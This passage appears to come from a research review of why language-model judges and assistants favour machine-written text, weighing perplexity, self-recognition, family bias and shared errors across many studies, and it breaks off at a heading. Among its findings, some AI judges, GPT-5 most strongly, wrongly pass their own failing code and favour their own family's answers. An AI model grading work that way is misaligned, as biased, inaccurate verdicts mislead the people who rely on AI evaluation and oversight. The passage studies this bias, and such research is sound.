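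Chat models learn from different data, so we can't infer from these results how a shopping assistant chooses. But the results show that a system built from a language model doesn't necessarily favor predictable text, and that a preference for machine text can come from the examples used in later training.

### Separating perplexity from style

Perplexity varies with several features that could directly affect a judge's scores. A numbered list is partly predictable, because "2." nearly always follows the first item. Confident, conventional phrasing is easier to predict than an unusual comparison. Longer texts often have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for the later words. If a judge favors tidy lists, its scores will correlate with perplexity even if predictability itself has no effect.

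To try to isolate the effect of length, Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine passages in their data, which were often shorter than the human ones, without changing their meaning. The retrievers trained on relevance labels still preferred the machine passages, though the size of the preference changed.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five chat models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in cases where exactly one was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing as few as two words of its explanation with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the correct answer. The edits probably didn't work just by making the text worse, because human raters found the edited and original versions equally good, and the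 edits had much less effect when the judge had written neither answer.

The familiarity account predicts this result, since a synonym the model would not have chosen usually raises perplexity. Mahbub and Feng instead attribute it to self-recognition, because the edits also made the judges worse at identifying their own text. The synonym test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Familiarity explains Mahbub and Feng's next result less well. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. If familiar wording were the main cause, this should have weakened the judge's preference for its own wrong answer, but the preference grew stronger. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separated the two answers, the judges chose the one they agreed with. By the standard of Roytburg and colleagues, that is bad grading rather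 than self-preference, because the judge would presumably have backed the same wrong answer from any model.

Perplexity could still play some part in this result. A sentence that supports a conclusion the model rejects may be hard for it to predict, even when written in the model's own style. But that difficulty would come from the content, and the explanation discussed here is about familiar wording.

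Wording does matter in other tests. Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so that one in the judge's own reasoning style supported the other model's correct option. The three stronger models became more likely to choose that option. In a programming task, a model judged its own failures better after its code was rewritten in a different style, although the rewritten code passed and failed the same tests.

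Chen, Wang and colleagues changed style more broadly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair to be either more attractive or humorous. With both answers in the attractive style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Style therefore seems to account for more than half of the preference in these two models. It isn't clear which part of style matters, because a full rewrite changes word choice, tone, structure and perplexity together.

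The measure also cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare each judge with other language models, and all of them may favor machine-style prose. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, acknowledges the same limit in its own comparison of three judges. A fall in self-preference on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that models no longer prefer machine text to human text.

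Statistical controls give mixed results. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that accounting for predictability reduced same-family preference by 61%. They do not treat this as a causal effect, and their measure of style did not separately capture markdown, lists or hedging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) still found self-preference among outputs with similarly low perplexity. Chae and colleagues point out that familiar wording also can't explain why a score changes when only the authorship label changes.

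The temperature experiment comes closest to varying only predictability, but it tested retrievers. A similar test for a shopping assistant would show it several machine-written advertisements for the same product, with the same facts, length and layout but different perplexity. If the assistant didn't prefer the ad with the lowest perplexity, perplexity would be a poor explanation for its choice of machine text over human text.

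## Models recognizing their own text

Mahbub and Feng explained the effect of their synonym edits by self-recognition: a judge favors an answer because it recognizes the answer as its own. For this to explain self-preference in everyday use, three premises must hold:

1. A model can tell its own text from text by others.
2. Recognizing a text as its own makes the model score it higher.
3. This happens even when nobody asks the model who wrote the text.

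### Whether models can recognize their text

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B could recognize their own summaries of news articles. They used 2,000 articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied human-written summaries. Each model was given an article and two summaries, one of them its own, and had to identify which one it had written. Its score was the average probability it assigned to the right answer across both orders of the summaries, so random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. The other two models scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

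Recognition was harder when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 almost always denied having written a summary, giving "yes" an average probability of 0.04 for its own summaries and 0.20 for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "yes", with average probabilities of 0.88 for its own summaries, 0.89 for GPT-4's and 0.77 for human ones. It seems GPT-3.5 could to some extent tell machine-written summaries from human ones, but could not tell which machine had written them.

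Later tests disagree. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of the ten had written a text, and their accuracy stayed near the 10% expected by chance. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, most were right less than 90% of the time. If each model wrote an equal share of the texts, always answering "no" would score 90%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other tests. Laine and colleagues found that some models scored clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked the answer that seemed best to them.

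Davidson's result gives reason for caution about the whole argument. If a model answers "which one did you write?" by choosing the text it considers better, its recognition and preference scores will be correlated even though it doesn't recognize its own writing.

Training as a chat assistant seems to help a model recognize its own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B did so in a range of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. The researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or deny having written a text. The chat model therefore has some internal signal connected with claims of authorship, which a habit of picking the best answer would not require.

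A model may also respond differently to its own text even when it isn't asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Across a wider set of models, the effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, where it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). A drop of 0.4 nats is like choosing among about a third fewer equally likely tokens.

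This doesn't necessarily mean that the model identifies the author, since under the perplexity explanation, familiar wording alone would produce the same result. The first premise therefore holds for some models in some formats, with stronger evidence when a model can compare two texts.

### Whether recognition raises scores

GPT-4 was the best of the three models at recognizing its own summaries and had the strongest self-preference. But it was also the most capable, which could explain both results. Panickssery and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries of 500 articles, then tested them on 500 others.

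The table gives the recognition and preference scores. A preference score is the probability a model assigns to its own summary when asked which of two summaries it prefers.

| Model and training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5, no fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
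| GPT-3.5, own summaries (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, random answers (XSUM) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to recognize its own summaries of XSUM articles, it also preferred them much more. Its self-recognition and self-preference scores rose on the other dataset too. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear.

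The researchers changed how well the model recognized its own summaries, and its preference for them changed too, which supports the view that recognition causes the preference. The training examples never told the model that its own summaries were better. Training could have improved the model's writing, which would justify a stronger preference, so the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after training. The judges slightly preferred the old ones, giving the new ones an average preference of 0.46. That average excludes some runs in which the writing had deteriorated, including cases where, according to Panickssery and colleagues, the summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2".

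However, fine-tuning may also have changed how the models answer this kind of question. The two tasks use almost the same prompt, which gives the model an article and two summaries and asks for "1" or "2". The main difference is whether the model has to pick the summary it wrote or the one it prefers. After hundreds of examples of the first task, a model may automatically give the same answer on the second. Its two scores would then be nearly equal whatever it had learned, and the results would fall on a straight line.

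The control experiments fit this suspicion. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, a task unrelated to authorship. Afterward, it gave its own summary a probability of 0.17 when asked which one it had written and 0.19 when asked which one it preferred. It was probably still choosing by length in both cases. Panickssery and colleagues count such results as further evidence of a linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference, but a model would also produce them if its answers didn't depend on the question.

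Training Llama 2 to answer at random raised its preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries from 0.51 to 0.75, so fine-tuning can create self-preference without teaching recognition. After training on 500 recognition examples from XSUM, Llama 2 had a recognition score of only 0.45 on that dataset, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after fine-tuning.

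A labeling experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. When the researchers labeled the XSUM summaries with their correct sources, GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average preference of 0.73. With the labels swapped, this fell to 0.32. So GPT-4 can favor a summary because it takes the summary to be its own, but here the labels identified the source, so GPT-4 didn't need to recognize its own text. The effect was also much weaker on CNN/DailyMail, where the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels hardly affected Llama 2's preferences.

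Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial. They distinguish the claim that better self-recognition strengthens self-preference in general from the claim that a model favors a particular text because it recognizes the text as its own. Their fine-tuning experiments address the first claim but can't settle the second.

### When nobody asks about authorship

Pombal and colleagues tested judges in a more natural setting, where the judge checked an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria and the prompt never mentioned authorship. Twelve models acted as both writers and judges. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and each criterion was whether the code passed a given test. IFEval supplied 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. It has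 no answer key, so a majority vote of five judges served as the reference.

The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = (judge's false-pass rate on its own answers) / (its average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%. For models from other families, the average was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20, by far the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, Gemma 3 27B had 1.03 and Qwen 3 235B had 0.83.

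A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the calculation using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 when it was Qwen 3 235B. The difficulty of the tests can't explain these results, although the margins of error are wide and the mistakes in GPT-5's failing code could still be subtler than the other model's.

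Self-preference was weaker elsewhere. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly so. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it was harder on its own answers than on those of unrelated models.

To look for causes, the researchers split the answers by perplexity and by recognition, which they measured by separately asking each judge whether it had written each answer. This analysis covers nine judges with downloadable weights, so it leaves out GPT-5 and the Claude models.

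| Answers compared | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge's own, recognized | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge's own, not recognized | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

If familiar wording fully explained self-preference, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed, the ratio should be close to 1 among the quarter of answers that are easiest for the judge to predict. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) and barely above 1 on HealthBench, and no self-preference remained on IFEval. The LiveCodeBench result is evidence against perplexity being the only cause, but predictability still varies within a group that large, and the judge's own answers may have been the most predictable in it. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios.

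On LiveCodeBench, judges were much too lenient with their own code when they recognized it and stricter than usual when they didn't. On HealthBench, recognized answers also fared better than unrecognized ones, but their ratio was only 1.01, which is almost no favoritism. On IFEval, the difference between recognized and unrecognized answers was within the margin of error.

These results are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. If a judge tends to claim code that looks correct, the code it "recognizes" will include the failures that fooled it most. Length could also contribute. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest. A useful check would be to examine other models' code that a judge wrongly claims as its own. If recognition raises scores, the judge should be too lenient with that code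 as well.

The third premise therefore has some support in programming and little in the other two settings. On IFEval, self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers side by side. This fits the recognition explanation, since models recognize their own text more easily when they see it next to another text, but a direct comparison could also strengthen other biases.

### How much self-preference is left to explain

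Models may favor their own text less than the early studies suggested, which would leave less for recognition to explain. Roytburg and colleagues reran four of those studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with the control described earlier, in which another model's failed answer replaces the judge's own. For example, Llama 3.1 8B backed its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

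Across 37,448 comparisons, judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With that uncertainty accounted for, half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The remaining bias was concentrated in certain models and tasks. Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong MMLU answers by 23 points, and Qwen2.5 72B by 19. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to prefer certain ways of arguing, which would not require them to recognize their own text.

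On the news summaries, the bias reversed. Before the correction, GPT-4 backed its own weaker summaries with a probability of about 49% on CNN/DailyMail and 47% on XSUM, but it backed other models' weaker summaries more often, by 18 and 23 points. This fits poorly with the recognition account, because GPT-4 was the only model that had clearly recognized its summaries. However, the samples were small (59 and 104 summaries), and GPT-5 decided which summary was weaker. The control also assumes that the substitute summary is about equally bad, which is harder to ensure for summaries than for multiple-choice answers.

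The 90% figure is an average over particular models and tasks, and many of the models were small ones from 2024. GPT-5's self-preference remained large under a similar control, on tests that both models had failed.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, so that a judge's choice of its own answer would not reflect better work. Two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the scores were within 0.25 points. Experts also sorted 1,000 of the hardest answers to compare, and their groupings agreed with the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers then compared how often a judge picked its own answer with a baseline from pairs that excluded its answers. Among 20 models, several that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones still favored their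 own, so uncertainty doesn't account for all self-preference. However, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after controls in a blind test on selected story ingredients, where there was no prose to recognize.

### Telling a model that it is another model

Experimenters can change which model a language model is told it is, though they can't easily change whether it wrote a text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) varied this stated identity in a word-association task. The model gets a list of positive and negative words and writes one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. A model that always pairs its own name with the positive words and the rival's with the negative ones scores 100%, and one with no preference scores 50%.

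GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini on its public website, but 51% and 53% through OpenAI's API. The researchers suspected that the website's hidden instructions included the model's name and that the API didn't provide it. When they added one line telling the model it was ChatGPT, the scores rose to 91% and 94%.

They then told GPT-4o that it was the rival model. Its preference for the name "GPT" fell to less than 1% in both comparisons, an almost complete reversal. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less consistently. Its preference for its own name over Claude's fell from 90% to 12% when the prompt said it was Claude. Against GPT, it fell from 99% to 56%, close to no preference. The effect also appeared when the researchers told models that they were "Kingo", a nonexistent language model, so it can't depend on what models learned about a real company.

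The models may just have been role-playing. To test this, Lehr and colleagues also told them to be neutral and unbiased, which made little difference. This doesn't rule out role-playing, since a model can play ChatGPT and try to be neutral at the same time. Merely mentioning a name doesn't explain the results, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for the other name.

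The assigned identity also affected advice. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favored the option connected with their assigned identity in 20.

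These experiments show that a stated identity can change a model's preferences, but they use names, companies and products rather than the model's own writing. They support one step in the recognition argument, that a model might associate a text with something good if it took the text to be its own. They don't show that it recognizes the text. A model may not even need to know its name to favor its own writing. The prompts in the summary experiments called the model "a helpful assistant and a news-article summarizer" without naming it, yet GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries.

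### From a model's own text to any machine's

Even if all three premises were true, they would explain only why a model favors its own text, not why a Qwen model picks an advertisement by GPT-4 over one by a person. In the product choices that Żatuchin recounted, models picked machine text almost as often when another model had written it, so self-recognition can't be the main reason for the preference for machine text.

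A broader version of the idea might explain more. A model could favor other machines' text because it mistakes that text for its own. GPT-3.5's answers fit this. When shown single summaries, it claimed GPT-4's as readily as its own and human ones less often. But GPT-4 denied writing nearly all the summaries and still had the strongest self-preference of the three models. To test the broader version, researchers could have a model score texts by one other model, then compare its scores for the texts it claims as its own with its scores for equally good texts it does not.

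## Own model, same family, or any machine

A judge that favors machine text could be favoring its own writing, writing by models in the same family, or all machine writing. The causes discussed so far predict different patterns. The table shows the advantage each cause predicts for each kind of text over equally good human text in a blind test.

| Cause | Own text | Same-family text | Other developers' text |
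|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Large | None | None |
| Familiar wording | Largest | Smaller | Smallest |
| Shared machine style | Equal | Equal | Equal |

The "shared machine style" explanation is that AI judges prefer smooth, evenly organized prose, whether or not they can easily predict it. If they instead prefer familiar text, meaning text they can easily predict, the preference should be strongest for a model's own writing, weaker for writing from its family, and weakest for writing from unrelated models. Models in one family usually share training data and methods, which makes each other's text easier to predict. A rival company's model could be just as familiar if its training were similar enough.

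### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues tested whether models prefer answers from their own family, using four families with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, on 194 prompts and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output. The two answers in each comparison shared one point, which was split evenly if the judge picked different winners in the two orders. A family's support from a judge is the average share of the point that its answers received.

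A simple measure of a judge's bias toward its own family is its support for that family's answers minus its average support for other families' answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the others 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair.

But the other judges liked Qwen's answers too, giving them 0.544 on average, and they gave Yi's only 0.421. The obvious measure therefore mixes favoritism with the quality of the answers. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with an estimate of each family's strength based on its wins and losses. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and compare the judges:

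Qwen: 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076

Yi: 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076

The Gemma and Llama families show the same bias. The lift was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 3.4 for Llama, and 6.7 overall (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

Part of that lift comes from the other judges. If the Yi judge favors Yi, it marks Qwen down when the two compete, which lowers Qwen's baseline. Judges gave their own families 0.551 on average, compared with the 0.500 expected without any family preference, so the bonus for a judge's own family is about 5 points.

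Position bias probably hides some of the preference. Judges changed their verdict with the order of the answers in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random error can't explain rates this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Contradictory verdicts count as ties, which dilutes any family preference. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but Awuni and colleagues don't offer this as a corrected estimate, since dropping the other pairs changes the mix of judges and questions.

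Comparing judges controls only for quality that all of them can detect. A Qwen judge might detect real merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss. To check, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of answers blind, then added the human verdicts to a regression on the pairs where two annotators agreed. The same-family coefficient barely moved, from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality, but there is no sign here that better answers explain the same-family lift.

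### What the 61% figure means

Same-family answers were much easier for the judges to predict. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for the rest, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added each answer's predictability to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer's odds advantage with a same-family judge dropped from about 35% to about 12%.

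Awuni and colleagues call the 61% fall in family preference descriptive. It doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. One reason is that coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a new variable is added, even if the effect doesn't work through that variable. Another is that, as noted earlier, training may make an answer both easier to predict and more to the judge's taste. Predictability may also partly reflect qualities that the judge has good reason to value.

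The measure of predictability also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, the results fit the gradient expected if judges favor familiar text. Self-recognition alone doesn't predict these results, since no judge had written any of the answers, and neither does a preference for machine style that applies equally to every model.

### Separating the judge from its family

Because no judge scored its own text, this experiment can't compare self-preference with same-family preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated both. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers. Three trained annotators also scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The researchers fitted this equation:

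judge's score = judge's leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + own-text bonus + family bonus + error

The equation also adjusts for differences between the qualities scored. The family bonus applies only to other models in the judge's family, so the judge's scores for its own answers don't inflate it.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and both families also overrated answers from their other models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The biases were small, with a typical self-bias of around 0.02, but that was enough to matter when ranking GPT-4o against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

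The two older Claude judges had almost no self-bias. Neither self-recognition nor familiarity easily explains this, since a judge should find its own text at least as familiar as text from another model in its family. But the equation estimates a single family bonus for all Claude judges, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was for those two.

"Family bias" here may also reflect style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues assume that, apart from this bias, people and model judges share the same tastes. If Claude judges like a certain tone more than people do, and Claude models write in that tone, the difference will appear as family bias in their equation. Controlling for length barely changed the result, but length is only one feature of style.

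Pombal and colleagues found that family bias could be nearly as strong as self-preference, or stronger. The table shows their ratio of wrongly passed code, where 1 means no favoritism.

| Judge | Own code | Same-family code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 |
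| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-oss-120B's only relative in the study was GPT-5, and it judged GPT-5's code more leniently than its own. Self-recognition doesn't predict this, unless GPT-oss often mistook GPT-5's code for its own. But these ratios compare one judge's treatment of different writers, the kind of comparison that made Qwen look so biased. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot. It would help to check whether unrelated judges also passed GPT-5's failed code unusually often.

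### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge may also approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they agree on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

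Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.5 on questions with four options. If they err independently, they will both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so they would agree by chance about 33% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, not just their top choices.

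Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The questions were 8,707 hard problems from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

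The pattern extended beyond families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own family from a ranking is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

Familiarity predicts a similar gradient, but shared errors can also produce one, even if the judge has no preference for any style of writing. If the judge and writer share a false belief, the judge will mark the writer's answer correct however it is worded. That would be a grading mistake rather than favoritism. Shared errors could explain part of the family bias in code, where two related models may overlook the same bug, but not a preference between two descriptions of the same product, because neither choice is wrong.

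Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If their judgments converge in the same way, the difference between a model from the same family and one from another family should shrink.

### Why comparisons among models can't settle the matter

None of these experiments can show a preference for machines over people, because models wrote every answer. If a judge gave all machine text ten extra points, both answers in a pair would get them and the verdict would stay the same. In the equation used by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the extra points would be counted as part of the judge's leniency.

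Judges also tend to agree on which machine writes best. In the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, the judges' rankings of the eleven writers had an average correlation of 0.63 when they saw only the letters, and 0.27 when they also saw the CV.

In the main résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, each judge compared its own text only with human text, so a judge that preferred its own could have been favoring machine text in general. The preference was strong in that experiment, but results were mixed when judges compared their own summaries with those of other models. On the study's measure, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 69% toward its own summaries against Llama 3.3 70B's and 28% against GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had no consistent preference for their own. A shared machine style fits these results better than self-recognition does, but the study did not test this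 directly because no judge compared another model's summary with the human one.

### A test with all four kinds of text

A decisive experiment would give each model judge four versions of the same item, written by a person, the judge itself, another model in its family and a model from a different family. All four would be unlabeled and contain the same facts at the same length. Suppose the versions are equally good, but a judge scores the human text 50, the other family's text 58, its own family's text 61 and its own text 62. The judge would be adding 8 points for machine text in general, 3 more for text from its family and 1 more for its own.

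With judges from several families, each machine text would be judged both by the model that wrote it and by models from other families. Researchers could then compare judges to cancel out differences in quality among the machine texts, as Awuni and colleagues did. That method doesn't work for the human text, because no judge wrote it or is related to its writer. Measuring the gap between human and machine text would still require an outside standard of quality, such as a large panel of readers who aren't told the source of each text. The human texts should also be new, so that the judges can't have seen them in training.

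Existing studies cover parts of this design. The records Żatuchin reanalyzed include human, own, same-family and rival text, but they have a human standard for only two of the writers, both GPT models.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* comes close to isolating a preference for text from any machine. Its only judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and the 100 AI stories came from five models by other developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's preference for the AI stories, described earlier, covered all 11 qualities. For novelty, it gave the AI stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 and the human stories 4.20. People gave them 3.18 and 3.03, a difference that was not significant. The researchers call the judge's pattern self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories.

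The human ratings in that study are a weaker benchmark than they seem. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and each story got only about two ratings. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many readers may have been comparing AI stories with machine-translated human ones. That could have hidden a difference in either direction.

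Newer models gave the opposite result on summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models from different developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The same five models served as judges, and the researchers left out each judge's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above a given model's in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, and human raters did so in 66% to 90%. A general preference for machine text should have made the judges favor the human summaries less than people did, but they favored them slightly more.

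The judges had to score how informative and faithful each summary was, and the human summaries did best on both. On coherence and conciseness, where style matters more, some models matched or slightly beat them. A general preference for machine text may therefore be weak when the task directs attention to content. The human summaries also came from existing datasets, so the judges may have seen some of them in training. Liu and colleagues checked for this with newly written summaries, and the human advantage grew. But that check was part of the human evaluation, so it doesn't rule out familiarity in the model judges.

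## Experiments that separate writing style, true author and authorship label

A text can sound machine-written, be machine-written, or be labeled as machine-written. When a judge in the tests by Laurito and colleagues picks GPT-4's unlabeled advertisement over a person's, we can't tell whether the wording or the author mattered, because both differ.

An experiment that separates all three would need twelve kinds of text: machine or human wording, by a machine or a human author, with an "AI" label, a "human" label or no label. The table shows what four causes predict for each kind, compared with unlabeled human wording by a human author. A plus means a higher score and a minus a lower one. The machine author is the judge itself, because self-recognition predicts nothing about other models' text. "AI in-group" means the judge favors text labeled "AI", and "AI penalty" means it marks such text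 down.

| Wording | Author | Label | Familiar wording | Self-recognition | AI in-group | AI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Judge | None | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | Judge | "AI" | + | + | + | − |
| Machine | Judge | "Human" | + | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | Person | None | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | Person | "AI" | + | 0 | + | − |
| Machine | Person | "Human" | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | Judge | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
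| Human | Judge | "AI" | 0 | 0 | + | − |
| Human | Judge | "Human" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | Person | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | Person | "AI" | 0 | 0 | + | − |
| Human | Person | "Human" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question mark indicates that a judge that recognizes its own prose under a "human" label could go by either the prose or the label. Scores should differ between the top and bottom halves of the table if wording matters, and within each group of three rows, where the text stays the same, if labels matter. Of the four causes, only self-recognition depends on the true author, and the table assumes that it works only when the wording reveals the author.

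### Cells that are hard to fill

Researchers usually put human text into machine wording by having a model rewrite it, as Huang and colleagues did with their search passages. But a rewrite has no clear author, because a person decided what to say and a model chose the words.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the author of a text's ideas from the author of its prose. The boundary between human and AI prose is still arbitrary. The paper counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, although the lightest edits in one of its datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, requires more editing than that before it counts a text as AI-assisted, so two research teams could classify the same essay differently.

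Texts that express a machine's ideas in human wording are even rarer. *IdeaLens* (2026) identifies only one suitable dataset, with 50 stories that people wrote from scratch, each following the outline of a model's story. Drafts that a model wrote and a person edited don't qualify, because most of the model's prose remains. Having a third model rewrite every text in one style, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, makes the wording more alike but also makes all of it machine wording.

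The cells with no label have a different problem, because newer models can often work out the author. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts in a large collection and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models are far better at this than those in the older self-recognition tests. They did much worse on text by other developers' models, and usually mistook text by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's.

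Models can sometimes also detect a machine's ideas in human wording. When people had written a model's story in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, though Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. Desai and colleagues asked the models about authorship directly. A model choosing a product might not infer an author without being asked, but because it could, a blind test with a recent model can't fully separate a response to the wording from a response to an inferred author.

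### Keeping the wording constant

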